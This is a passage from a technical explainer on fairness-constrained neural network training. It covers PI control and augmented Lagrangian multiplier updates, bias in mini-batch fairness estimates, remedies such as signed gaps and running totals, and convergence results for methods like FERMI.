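Overshoot can also waste a network's capacity. In an image-recognition test that allowed 30% of the prunable part of a network to stay active, plain ascent ended at about 16%, while the controller ended almost exactly at 30%. Training accuracy was 95.9% with plain ascent and 97.4% with the controller. On a harder version that limited each layer to 10%, the controller's test accuracy averaged only 42.8% and varied widely between runs, while resetting λ to zero gave 73.1%.

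### The fairness experiment

Sohrabi and colleagues tested exact demographic parity on the Adult data, comparing the positive-prediction rate in each of ten sex-and-race groups with the overall rate. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and trained on batches of 512. To reduce noise, they updated the multipliers only once per epoch, or about every 59 primal steps, using the exact violation over all 30,162 training records.

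| | Largest violation | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 points | – |
| Plain ascent | about 1.7 | 89% |
| PI control, ν = 0.99 | about 1.7 | 92.4% |

The controller also reduced the violation faster, but the final result was no fairer. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect that training on mini-batches cannot bring the violation below 1.7 points, because different batches pull the constraints in different directions.

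The accuracy improvement is weaker evidence than it looks because it was measured on training data. The network classified 92.4% of the Adult training records correctly, but it probably memorised some of them, since the linear classifiers described earlier were right only about 84% of the time on new people. Sohrabi and colleagues also tuned two extra settings for the controller, trying gains from 0.01 to 100 and five values of ν.

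With ν = 0, the multipliers became noisy and training became unstable. Each violation is exact, but the weights fluctuate from batch to batch, and the violation fluctuates with them. With the gains used, $\kappa_i = 0.03$ and $\kappa_p = 5$, a lasting one-point violation adds 0.0003 to λ per epoch, while a one-point jump between epochs adds 0.05. At ν = 0.99, only a hundredth of that jump reaches λ immediately.

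### The augmented Lagrangian

Another way to steady training is to leave the dual step alone and add a squared violation to the objective. For an equality constraint $v(\theta) = 0$, the augmented Lagrangian is

$$L_c(\theta,\lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda v(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}v(\theta)^2$$

For an inequality, the added terms become $\frac{1}{2c}\big[\max(0, \lambda + c\,v)^2 - \lambda^2\big]$, so the penalty adds no gradient when the network is already well within its limit. In both cases the primal step is the ordinary one with λ replaced by $\lambda + c\,v$, cut off at zero for an inequality. The $c\,v$ part supplies some of the weight on the constraint and disappears as soon as the violation does, so less of that weight has to build up in λ. Because λ supplies the rest, $c$ can be much smaller than it would have to be with a squared penalty alone.

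The squared term can also close the duality gap. In the earlier two-model example, model 1 had an error of 0.10 and a violation of 0.20, while model 2 had an error of 0.20 and met the limit. No ordinary multiplier raised the dual function above 0.167. With λ = 0 and the squared penalty, model 1 scores $0.10 + 0.02c$ and model 2 scores 0.20. Any $c$ above 5 therefore selects model 2 without randomizing between the two models, and the dual value equals the constrained optimum of 0.20.

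*AL-CoLe* proves that the duality gap is zero if the loss is bounded below, the set of allowed weights is closed, the network and losses are continuous, and the weights that have low loss and nearly satisfy the constraints form a closed and bounded set. It describes these assumptions as mild, but the last one fails for a standard ReLU network with unrestricted weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the set is unbounded. Limiting the size of the weights would make it bounded.

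Even then, the best λ and $c$ may exist only as a limit. Finite values are guaranteed to be enough only if the functions are smooth, which rules out ReLU networks and the absolute gap. Training is guaranteed to end at a compliant network only if each round minimises the augmented Lagrangian more exactly than the last. If it does, the final network can be used without choosing at random among several networks.

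*AL-CoLe* ran the same kind of COMPAS experiment as Elenter and colleagues, limiting the classifier's sensitivity to recorded gender and race rather than the gap between groups. Changing the recorded gender altered 7.6% of the final network's predictions with the ordinary Lagrangian and 1.5% with the augmented one, which also gave slightly better test accuracy and much steadier multipliers. A random mixture of the ordinary method's networks did about as well as the augmented method. Both methods used the same settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well the ordinary method would do with a dual step tuned for it.

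### FairALM

Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *FairALM*, brought the augmented approach to fairness in image recognition. They reach the squared term by a different route. Let $d = \mu_0 - \mu_1$ be the difference between two groups' error rates, and penalise moving λ away from its last value $\lambda_t$:

$$f + \lambda d - \frac{1}{2\eta}(\lambda - \lambda_t)^2$$

The best λ is $\lambda_t + \eta d$, which is the plain dual step. Substituting it gives $f + \lambda_t d + \frac{\eta}{2}d^2$, an augmented Lagrangian with $c = \eta$.

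For deep networks, however, Lokhande and colleagues replace the square with a linear upper bound, and the primal step minimises

$$f + (\lambda_t + \eta)\mu_0 - (\lambda_t - \eta)\mu_1 \;=\; f + \lambda_t(\mu_0 - \mu_1) + \eta(\mu_0 + \mu_1)$$

The new term doesn't depend on the gap. If both groups have an error rate of 20%, the squared term is zero, but the new term adds $0.4\eta$. It lowers both groups' errors whether or not they are equal, so it can't damp λ the way the squared term does.

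The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, fit this reading. The classifiers had to predict which faces annotators had labelled attractive. FairALM missed 17.0% of the men with that label and 6.6% of the women, while an earlier method based on altering the data representation missed 25.2% and 12.8%. FairALM's miss rates were six to eight points lower for both groups, but the gap between the groups shrank only from 12.4 points to 10.4. Overall error was about the same, at 24.5% for FairALM and 24.1% for the earlier method.

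Lokhande and colleagues also compared FairALM with a plain Lagrangian on pairs of activities in photographs:

| Activities | Plain: error | Plain: gap | FairALM: error | FairALM: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking or driving | 2.4% | 3.5 | 3.6% | 0 |
| Shaving or moisturising | 12.4% | 12.0 | 20.0% | 0 |
| Washing or saluting | 3.7% | 0 | 7.3% | 0 |
| Assembling or hanging | 5.0% | 5.8 | 2.5% | 0 |

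FairALM reached a zero gap on all four pairs but made more errors on three of them. The paper's text says that FairALM had a lower error on shaving, which these figures contradict. The plain method was allowed a gap of about 5 points, so its 3.5-point gap on cooking was within the limit. Each result also comes from the setting with the smallest gap among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, a rule that favours very small gaps.

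For a finite list of classifiers, their convergence theorem gives an error that shrinks roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for Agarwal and colleagues' game. But the faster rate requires a dual step of $1/T$ divided by the round number, so over 1,000 rounds λ could move by at most about 0.008. The theorem still holds, because the penalty on moving λ becomes just as severe, but it gives little information about whether the gap gets small.

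### Optimistic ascent and the augmented Lagrangian

Optimistic dual ascent treats the latest change in the violation as a forecast of the next one:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta v_t + \omega(v_t - v_{t-1})\big)$$

This is PI control without smoothing, with $\eta = \kappa_i$ and $\omega = \kappa_p$, so the second table above also shows optimistic ascent. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that optimistic ascent is also closely related to the squared penalty.

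For an equality constraint the proof is short. The augmented method's primal step uses the price $m_{t+1} = \lambda_t + c\,v_t$, where λ follows plain ascent, $\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \eta v_t$. Since $\lambda_{t-1} = m_t - c\,v_{t-1}$,

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta v_t + c\,(v_t - v_{t-1})$$

This is the optimistic update with $\omega = c$. If their starting values match, both methods apply the same effective multiplier to the same gradients and produce the same weights at every step. This also holds if the primal step uses Adam or another first-order optimiser (one that uses only gradients).

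The two-rate problem has an inequality constraint, but its multiplier stays above zero after the start, so we can check the equivalence there too. With $c = \eta = 0.5$, the augmented method stores multipliers of 0.1125, 0.1875 and 0.234 after its first three rounds. Adding half the current violation to each gives 0.225, 0.2625 and 0.281, the values of λ in rounds 2 to 4 of the PI table.

For general inequality constraints, the two methods can follow different paths because the augmented method clips negative values to zero in two places and the optimistic method does so in one. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both still converge locally to the same solutions if each constraint either has a positive multiplier or is strictly satisfied.

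This explains why, in the earlier example of minimising $\cos x$ with $\sin x$ at most 0.5, a damped update found the solution when every fixed penalty weight and the plain multiplier update failed. At that solution, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of about −1.15, so gradient descent moves away from it. The squared term adds $0.75c$ to the second derivative, which makes it positive once $c$ exceeds about 1.54. By the equivalence, optimistic ascent with ω above 1.54 and small enough steps can settle there too.

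The equivalence holds only with exactly one first-order primal step per dual step. If the network takes several, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian method, and the rest minimise the ordinary Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed. In that case, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. They also say their theory explains Sohrabi and colleagues' classification results, but the theorem doesn't cover the fairness experiment, which took about 59 primal steps per dual step and smoothed the violations.

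### Choosing the settings

Because ω behaves like $c$, the usual advice about penalty weights applies to it. A larger value damps oscillation and makes more solutions reachable, but past a point it slows convergence. In the two-rate problem, 0.5 is the smallest ω that removes the oscillation, and at that value λ's distance from 0.3 halves every round. At ω = 1, the distance shrinks by only a quarter per round. Above 2.75, the rates swing back and forth without settling unless the primal step is smaller.

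The right value of ω depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien borrow a schedule from the augmented Lagrangian method that doubles ω whenever the violation hasn't shrunk by at least 1% since the last step, and stops doubling it once the violation is small. On a one-variable problem, this schedule reduced the multiplier's overshoot and let the variable reach its solution without passing it. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\kappa_p$ and then searching for $\kappa_i$ around a step size that suits plain ascent.

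### Noisy violations

Optimistic ascent is the most sensitive to noise because it depends on the difference between two noisy measurements. If errors are independent from round to round, the gains used in the Adult experiment would, without smoothing, make the noise in each update about 240 times that of plain ascent. Smoothing with ν = 0.99 would reduce the ratio to less than three. The doubling schedule for ω is also risky, since a violation that is mostly noise fails the 1% test about half the time.

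Smoothing has a drawback when there is no noise to remove. On the iris problem, Sohrabi and colleagues found no gain settings that worked with ν = 0.9, and they recommend ν = 0 when the violation can be measured without noise.

The augmented Lagrangian avoids differencing, but its effective multiplier includes $c$ times the latest violation, so a large $c$ adds batch noise to the weight updates. Squaring a batch estimate also biases the penalty. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of the estimate, so training can lower the penalty partly by reducing sampling noise instead of unfairness. The theory in *AL-CoLe* uses averages over the full training set, while SSL-ALM adapts the augmented approach to random samples. FairALM updates λ on every batch, and its results on CelebA were similar for dual steps from 20 to 80, but its deep-network version has no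 squared term to amplify the noise.

Smoothed PI control therefore has the best direct evidence of coping with noise, but only when violations are measured on the whole training set. That result may not apply when λ is updated on every batch. In that case, a small dual step is a more cautious starting point because it averages the noise over many batches.

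## What a mini-batch reveals about fairness

A small dual step averages the noise over many batches, but this only helps if the errors cancel. They do cancel as long as the gap keeps its sign. Suppose men's rate is 10 points higher than women's in one batch and 10 points lower in the next. The signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps average 10 points. With $\hat g$ for the gap in a random batch and $g$ for the gap in the full data,

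$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g| \;\ge\; |\mathbb{E}\,\hat g| = |g|$$

The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps cancel on the right side but not on the left. The absolute batch gap therefore overestimates unfairness on average.

### A fair classifier that looks unfair

Take a classifier that gives a positive prediction to exactly 30% of men and 30% of women, in data with 80% men and 20% women. A batch of 100 has about 80 men and 20 women. By chance alone, the men's rate is typically off by 5 points and the women's by 10. The standard deviation of the gap is

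$$s = \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \left(\tfrac{1}{80} + \tfrac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.115$$

and the average absolute gap is about $0.8s$, or 0.091. So this perfectly fair classifier shows an average gap of 9.1 points. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, to 0.029 at 1,000 and 0.009 at 10,000.

The bias is largest when the true gap is small. With the same amount of noise, the average absolute batch gap in points would be:

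| Batch size | True gap 0 | True gap 5 | True gap 10 | True gap 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 |

The bias hardly matters early in training, when the gap is wide. It grows as the network approaches the limit, which is when an accurate estimate of the gap matters most for updating the multiplier.

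Other criteria have the same problem. In the 80-to-20 example, the disparate impact ratio averages about 0.75 in batches of 100, so a classifier with a true ratio of 1 fails the four-fifths rule on average. Equalized odds is worse, because each comparison uses only the people with one true label. With the mix in the earlier table of 300 people, a batch of 100 has about 27 high-earning men and 7 high-earning women. A classifier that misses 20% of each group would show an average false-negative gap of about 14 points.

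Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, find the same upward bias in measures that auditors use to compare many groups, such as the largest distance from the average. They show that the excess in the variance of the groups' rates equals the average of the groups' sampling variances, so an auditor can estimate and subtract it. On a real data set, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction. They warn that a biased measurement can lead a developer to add unnecessary fairness constraints that make the model less useful for everyone.

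### What the false signal does to training

The multiplier λ can grow even when the classifier is already fair. With a tolerance of 0.05 and batches of 100, the fair classifier has an average violation of 0.091 − 0.05 = 0.041. A dual step of 0.01 therefore raises λ by about 0.0004 per batch. With 30,000 records, an epoch has 300 batches, so λ grows by about 0.12 per epoch.

The rising multiplier changes the weights so that the network distinguishes less and less between people. When women are ahead in a batch, it is usually because the batch happens to contain high-scoring women and low-scoring men. The fairness term lowers those women's scores and raises those men's. When men are ahead, it lowers the scores of high-scoring men and raises those of low-scoring women. Over many batches, high scores fall and low scores rise in both groups, while the true gap stays at zero.

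A small calculation shows where this ends. Suppose the best probabilities average 0.3 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Let the network keep a fraction $k$ of each person's distance from the average, and use the average squared error as the loss. Soft predictions are less noisy than yes-or-no decisions, so the average absolute gap in a batch of 100 is now about $0.06k$. Leaving out a constant, the Lagrangian is

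$$0.09\,(1-k)^2 + \lambda\,(0.06k - \varepsilon)$$

For a given multiplier, the best $k$ is $1 - \lambda/3$. The multiplier rises until $0.06k$ equals the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Final λ | k | A score of 0.9 becomes | Original score needed to pass a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 1 point | 2.5 | 1/6 | 0.40 | none is high enough |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | none is high enough |

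With a tolerance of 5 points, the damage is limited to people whose scores were just above the cut-off, but with a tolerance of 1 point, the classifier predicts "low" for everybody. If 30% of people are positive, its accuracy is then 70%, the same as with no model.

The dual step can instead count real decisions, as FairGrad does. If it then takes their absolute gap, the noise starts at 9.1 points, when 30% of predictions are positive. It falls to 5 points only when that rate has dropped to about 7% or risen to about 93%.

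The calculation assumes that the network shrinks everyone's scores equally. But a network that can infer a person's group can reduce the noise with a smaller increase in loss by shrinking women's scores more, because women's scores account for four fifths of the noise but only a fifth of the loss. With a tolerance of 5 points, the best solution shrinks women's scores by about 21% and men's by only 2%. The noise therefore reduces accuracy most for the smaller group, which the constraint may have been meant to protect.

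Troxell and colleagues saw networks collapse in this way when training with fixed fairness penalties. When judging whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, their penalised networks classified about 50% of the photographs correctly, while networks with a built-in fairness layer classified between 81% and 92% correctly. They attribute the collapse to very heavy penalty weights, so this isn't a clean test of batch noise. But a multiplier also becomes a heavy weight if noise keeps pushing it up.

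FNNC has this problem because Padala and Gujar constrain the average of the absolute batch gaps. With their batches of 500 or 1,000, a fair network in the example with soft predictions would show an average gap of 2.7 or 1.9 points. This is harmless with a tolerance of 5 points but not with a tolerance of 1. A network whose average absolute batch gap is within the limit should also have a true gap within it, but the overly strict constraint reduces accuracy.

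### Keeping the sign

Given how many men and women a batch contains, each group's average in the batch is an unbiased estimate of its average in the full data. The same is therefore true of the signed gap, provided both groups are present. This favours the two one-sided limits over the single absolute limit:

$$\lambda_+ \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda_+ + \eta(\hat g - \varepsilon)), \qquad \lambda_- \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda_- + \eta(-\hat g - \varepsilon))$$

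For the fair classifier, both violations now average −0.05, so both multipliers tend towards zero. They don't stay exactly there, because an unlucky batch can raise either one. Squaring the update and averaging over a long run gives a limit on how large they get:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_+] \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,(s^2 + \varepsilon^2)}{2\varepsilon} \approx 0.16\,\eta$$

Each multiplier averages at most 0.08 with a dual step of 0.5, and at most 0.0016 with a step of 0.01. The absolute version has no such limit while the classifier is unchanged.

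With batches of 100, the noise still has a standard deviation more than twice the tolerance, so the latest batch provides little evidence about whether the network complies.

A smaller bias can return if the same batch updates the multiplier and then the weights, as in the basic loop, because the multiplier used for the weights already contains $\eta \hat g$ from this batch. For exact parity with one signed multiplier, this adds the gradient of $\frac{\eta}{2}\hat g^2$, a squared penalty whose average includes the batch's sampling noise. The effect is mild, and in the example above a dual step of 0.5 would shrink the scores by about 1.5%. Using the multiplier from before the batch avoids this bias but makes the overshoot worse, as the two-rate problem showed.

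### Batches without a group

All of this assumes that both groups are present in the batch. If a group makes up 2% of the data, the chance that a random batch of 64 contains none of its members is $0.98^{64}$, or about 27%. Another 36% of batches contain exactly one, so with yes-or-no decisions the group's measured rate in those batches is either 0 or 100%.

The problem gets worse when a developer combines attributes. According to Lum and colleagues, some groups defined by race and gender in the Adult data have fewer than 50 members, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. A group of 50 among 30,000 records is missing from about 43% of batches of 500.

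The training code needs a rule for these batches:

- **Do nothing special.** The missing group's rate is zero divided by zero, which many programs store as "not a number". If this value reaches the weights, it ruins the whole network.
- **Add a tiny number to the denominator.** This common fix avoids the error but sets the missing group's rate to zero. If both groups have a true rate of 30%, the 27% of batches without the small group each show a gap of 30 points in the majority's favour. That adds 8 points to the average signed gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, training would push the small group's rate more than 4 points above the majority's to compensate.
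- **Skip the fairness term.** The signed gap stays unbiased, but 27% of batches do nothing for fairness. The code should also leave the multiplier unchanged, since treating the gap as zero would lower it.
- **Draw again until the group appears.** This changes the loss, because the accepted batches contain too many members of the small group. Its share rises from 2% to about 2.8%.

Skipping is the simplest of these options that does no harm. Its main weakness is that a batch with a single group member still counts, and the full fairness term applies to that member's prediction.

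### Unbiased estimates from very small batches

Rychener and colleagues prove the upward bias for a family of fairness penalties that apply an increasing, convex function to the distance between the two groups' score distributions. Their proof uses the cancellation argument twice, once for the distance and once for the convex function. They also show that the bias is strictly positive when the two groups have identical distributions, unless everyone gets the same score.

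They then remove the bias for squared distances. The idea is easiest to see for the squared gap in average predictions. Squaring a group's average multiplies every person's score by every score in the group, including their own. The products of scores with themselves cause the bias, so the corrected estimate leaves them out:

$$\hat u = \text{average of } p_i p_j \text{ over pairs of different men} \;+\; \text{the same for women} \;-\; 2\,\bar p_{\text{men}}\,\bar p_{\text{women}}$$

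The five-person batch from the description of FNNC had men at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and women at 0.6 and 0.2. The gap between the two averages was 0.2, so the plain square is 0.04. The corrected estimate is 0.317 + 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.043. A squared gap can't be negative, but the estimate has to be negative in some batches to be right on average.

Forming pairs requires at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has reached its target size and contains at least two from each group. Extending batches this way would over-represent the rarer group in the loss, so they reweight the extended batches. If a batch has to grow to 90 people to find a second woman, the two women's losses together get the weight that one person's loss would get in a batch of 89. Both the loss and the penalty then have unbiased gradients, which stochastic gradient descent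 needs for its usual convergence guarantees.

They compared the corrected and uncorrected versions on a synthetic prediction task, using a network with 20 hidden neurons and batches of 4 or 50. Without the correction, the network learned quickly with batches of 4 but stopped improving after about 500 samples, at a relatively high test loss. With batches of 50, it learned more slowly but was still improving after 4,000 samples. With the correction, it learned quickly with batches of 4 and also reached a low loss.

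A second test used survey data on drug use, with race as the protected attribute and 1,413 people in the training set. Without a fairness penalty, the classifier was at least 80% accurate and its unfairness was about 20 points, measured at the cut-off where the groups differed most. The uncorrected penalty reduced unfairness, but its results depended heavily on batch size. The corrected penalty kept unfairness low and accuracy high at every batch size tested.

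This is good evidence that the bias matters in practice, not only in proofs. Two papers on other fair-training methods report a similar pattern on the Adult data: *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), with batches of 1 to 64, and *Dr. FERMI* (2023), with batches of 2 and 8. But in all these tests, researchers compared their own methods with rivals, and Rychener and colleagues used a fixed penalty weight. The bias could affect a learned multiplier more, because the multiplier accumulates it from batch to batch.

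The correction compares all pairs in a batch, so memory use grows with the square of the batch size. Rychener and colleagues also used batches of 2,048 in their main experiments on Adult and COMPAS, even though the method's main appeal is that it works with small batches.

The signed gap is a better choice than the corrected squared gap for limiting the ordinary parity gap. With batches of 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, the noise in the signed gap is 2.3 times the tolerance, while the noise in the corrected squared gap is about seven times the squared tolerance. The squared gap is more useful for comparing whole distributions of scores, where the difference has no single sign.

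### How large a batch is large enough

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, a software library of fairness penalties, measured how batch size biases estimates of unfairness. They took a classifier trained without a fairness penalty on a large census income data set and split the 39,133 test records into batches of different sizes. For each size, they averaged a smooth version of the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. Small batches gave averages that were too high, but from about 1,024 records the average closely matched the value for the whole test set. They call the results for very small batches mostly meaningless, because some groups are missing, and they used batches of 4,096 in their own experiments "to be on the safe side".

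A batch size of 1,024 is probably too small for a network close to its fairness limit, because that figure came from a deliberately unfair classifier. As the table of true gaps showed, the bias in the mini-batch estimate is hard to see when the true gap is wide. In the 80-to-20 example, a fair classifier would still show an average gap of 2.9 points in batches of 1,024 and 1.4 points in batches of 4,096.

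The batch size needed therefore depends on the tolerance. With absolute gaps, the fair classifier's average violation is positive in batches smaller than about 330 for a tolerance of 5 points, or about 8,400 for a tolerance of 1 point. Both batch sizes increase if the minority group is smaller.

Maheshwari and Perrot got more encouraging results from FairGrad. They trained linear models on CelebA with several batch sizes, and the models were fair and reasonably accurate at every size. Larger batches only made the fairness results slightly more consistent. This fits the argument about signs, since FairGrad's multipliers rise and fall with signed differences, which lets the noise cancel. Maheshwari and Perrot still recommend larger batches where possible.

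### Reducing the noise

The options differ in how much noise they remove and in what they cost. The table gives the average absolute gap that the fair 80-to-20 classifier would show:

| Method | Apparent gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 100 | 9.1 points | – |
| 50 men and 50 women per batch | 7.3 | Needs a reweighted loss |
| Random batches of 400 | 4.6 | A quarter as many weight updates per epoch |
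| Running average of signed gaps | 2.1 | Reacts about 10 batches late |
| Whole training set | 0 | An extra pass through the data |

Using larger batches is the easiest way to reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many records per batch. With 30,000 training records, batches of 10,000 would leave only three weight updates per epoch.

**Sampling each group equally** makes little difference with an 80-to-20 split. With a 2% group, it puts 32 members in each batch of 64 instead of about one, which makes the variance of the gap roughly 13 times smaller and ensures that no batch lacks the group. But *FairBatch* (2020), a method that adjusts the make-up of batches to improve fairness, notes that the batch gradient is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the overall loss. Correcting the bias requires a weight of 1.96 for each majority record and 0.04 for each minority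 record. The variance of the loss estimate then almost doubles, because the batch contains only about half as many majority records as before. Memorisation is also a risk, since the network sees each member of a 600-member group about 25 times in what used to be one epoch.

A milder version fixes each group's share of every batch at its share of the data. Rychener and colleagues do this when they have a finite data set, and so don't need batches of varying size. The loss needs no reweighting except to correct for rounding, but a group that makes up 2% of the data still has only one or two members in a batch of 64.

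Fixed group shares also matter if a developer enforces the limit on every batch separately. Suppose one batch has 90 men and 10 women who all score 0.6, and another has 10 men and 90 women who all score 0.2. Neither batch has a gap, but over both batches men average 0.56 and women 0.24. Troxell and colleagues prove that meeting the limit in every batch guarantees meeting it overall when group shares are constant, and that the more the shares vary, the further the overall gap can exceed the limit. Randomly shuffled training data rarely produce such extremes, but records sorted by date or region might.

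**Running averages** work only if the code averages the signed gaps before taking the absolute value. Averaging absolute gaps gives a steadier estimate, but of the wrong quantity. The running average in the table keeps 90% of its old value at each batch, which reduces the noise about as much as a batch of 1,900 would. However, the average lags because some of its gaps come from older weights. In the two-rate problem, λ passed its correct value after three rounds, so a delay of ten batches could make the overshoot considerably worse unless the dual step is small.

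An even better method is to keep running totals of the positive predictions and the people in each group, then divide the first by the second. A batch without women adds nothing to either of the women's totals, so missing groups need no special rule. If the totals keep 99% of their old value at each batch, then with batches of 64 they cover about 128 members of a group that makes up 2% of the data, but they lag by about 100 batches.

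**Whole-dataset dual updates** remove the sampling error from the multiplier, but the primal step still uses batches. If it uses the absolute batch gap, it will keep compressing the scores whenever λ is above zero. Taking the gap's sign from the full data fixes this. If men were ahead in the last full pass, the primal step lowers men's scores and raises women's in every batch, even in batches where women are ahead.

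Exact measurement doesn't help with groups missing from the primal step. This may partly explain why the exact dual updates of Sohrabi and colleagues still left a violation of about 1.7 points on the Adult data. A group of 50 people would be absent from about 43% of their batches of 512. Those batches provide no information about how to change the weights to correct that group's rate, however accurate its multiplier is.

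Signed gaps and fixed group shares are the obvious first choice for a parity limit between two groups, because they remove the bias with almost no overhead. If the smallest group has only a few members per batch, the developer can add running totals or measure the gap on the whole training set.

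## Convergence guarantees when batches are small

Even with unbiased gradients, there is no proof that training finds the best network within a fairness limit. For a non-convex objective, computing even a local minimum is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore prove only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be an excellent solution, a poor local minimum or a saddle, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others.

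A typical theorem gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to bring the expected length of the gradient down to at most ε. This ε is the accuracy of the stationary point and is separate from the tolerance on the gap. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth loss needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many. Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu (2025) note in *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* that this order is the best possible under the same assumptions, even without constraints.

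### Biased gradients and linear multipliers

Suppose an objective has the gradient $2\theta$, but the batch estimates average $2\theta + 0.2$. Training settles where the average step is zero, at $\theta = -0.1$, where the true gradient is −0.2. It settles there even with smaller steps and more batches. The absolute batch gap causes this kind of error, whereas the effect of noise that averages zero fades as the steps shrink.

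The multiplier also makes the objective non-smooth. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best λ jumps from 0 to its cap $C$ as soon as the violation $v$ turns positive. The maximum over λ, $f + C\max(0, v)$, therefore has a kink at $v = 0$, where training should often end. The gradient can stay large right next to a solution at the kink, just as the slope of $|x|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at $x = 0$. Theorems for such functions therefore guarantee only a point close to a nearly stationary one.

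The proof is easier if the objective is strongly concave in the variable being maximised, meaning it curves downwards at some minimum rate. That variable then has a single best value, which moves smoothly as the weights change, so small steps can track it.

| Problem | Gradient evaluations | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Maximum over a strongly concave variable | ε⁻⁵ | 32 times |
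| Maximum over a merely concave variable, such as a capped λ | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |

A developer can add the missing curvature by subtracting $\frac{c}{2}\lambda^2$ from the Lagrangian, but this changes the solution. In the two-rate problem, the multiplier then settles at $0.3/(1+c)$. With $c = 0.1$, the gap ends at 12.7 points instead of 10.

### How FERMI makes fairness an average over records

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues avoid the linear term in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*. Their method, FERMI, adds a measure of dependence between decision and group to the loss, with a fixed weight λ. For demographic parity, the measure is

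$$D = \sum_{j,r} \frac{P(j,r)^2}{P(j)\,P(r)} - 1$$

where $j$ is the decision, $r$ is the group and $P(j,r)$ is the share of people with both. $D$ is zero exactly when the decision is independent of the group. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it is a rescaled squared gap:

$$D = \text{gap}^2 \cdot \frac{P(\text{men})\,P(\text{women})}{P(\text{high})\,P(\text{low})}$$

In the table of 300 people, this gives 0.24² × 0.222/0.230, or about 0.056.

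Computing $D$ on a batch gives a biased estimate, because it squares and divides noisy averages. FERMI removes the squares and the division with an identity that holds for any $p$ and any positive $q$:

$$\frac{p^2}{q} = \max_w \,(2wp - w^2 q)$$

The maximum is at $w = p/q$. Applying the identity to each term of the sum, with $p = P(j,r)/\sqrt{P(r)}$ and $q = P(j)$, gives

$$D = \max_W \sum_{j,r}\left[\frac{2\,w_{rj}\,P(j,r)}{\sqrt{P(r)}} - w_{rj}^2\,P(j)\right] - 1$$

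The matrix $W$ has one entry for each combination of group and decision. The group shares $P(r)$ don't depend on the network, so the program computes them once before training. The other probabilities are averages of the network's outputs over people, and for a fixed $W$ they now appear without squares. The whole expression is therefore an average of one contribution per person. With the best $W$ for the 300 people, the contributions are:

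| | Predicted high | Predicted low |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| Woman | −0.99 | 0.47 |

These contributions again average 0.056 over all 300 people. Changing a woman's prediction from low to high lowers her contribution by 1.46, and changing a man's from high to low lowers his by 0.63. Because $W$ stores the comparison between the groups, even a batch containing one woman and no men is enough to determine the direction of the network's update.

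Training starts with $W = 0$ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of any size.
2. Move the network's weights to lower the loss plus λ times the average contribution.
3. Move $W$ to raise the average contribution, and pull it back if it leaves a preset ball.

The program returns the network from a randomly chosen iteration because the theorem bounds the average gradient over the run, not the gradient at the last iteration.

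Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches a near-stationary point in on the order of ε⁻⁵ gradient evaluations for every batch size, including one. The proof requires a smooth network and loss, which excludes ReLU networks because their activation function, $\max(0,t)$, has a kink. It also requires each decision to keep some minimum share of the predictions, because the curvature in $w_{rj}$ is $2P(j)$, which vanishes if the network stops predicting "high" for anyone. Without that minimum share, the bound rises to the order of ε⁻⁸ evaluations. A second theorem extends the result from the training data to the whole population if training makes a single pass through enough independent records, but it doesn't specify how many.

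Small batches save memory, but they aren't necessarily the fastest way to reach an accurate stationary point. Batches of order ε⁻² reduce the total number of gradient evaluations to order ε⁻⁴, and using the whole data set at each iteration takes only order ε⁻² iterations. With 30,000 records and equal hidden constants, using the whole data set would need fewer gradient evaluations than tiny batches once ε fell below about 0.03.

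FERMI also doesn't let the user set a limit on the gap. It learns $W$ but keeps λ fixed, so the user has to retrain with different values of λ to find one that gives the required gap. Learning λ to enforce a limit on $D$ would bring back the linear term, and the ε⁻⁵ theorem would no longer apply.

### FERMI with batches of 1 to 64

Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression models for demographic parity on the Adult data, using batches of 1 to 64, and compared FERMI with three other fairness penalties. FERMI gave the best trade-off between error and unfairness at every batch size, and with batches of 4 it nearly matched its full-data result. With batches of 1, none of the other penalties beat a baseline that randomly replaces the model's predictions with the majority label.

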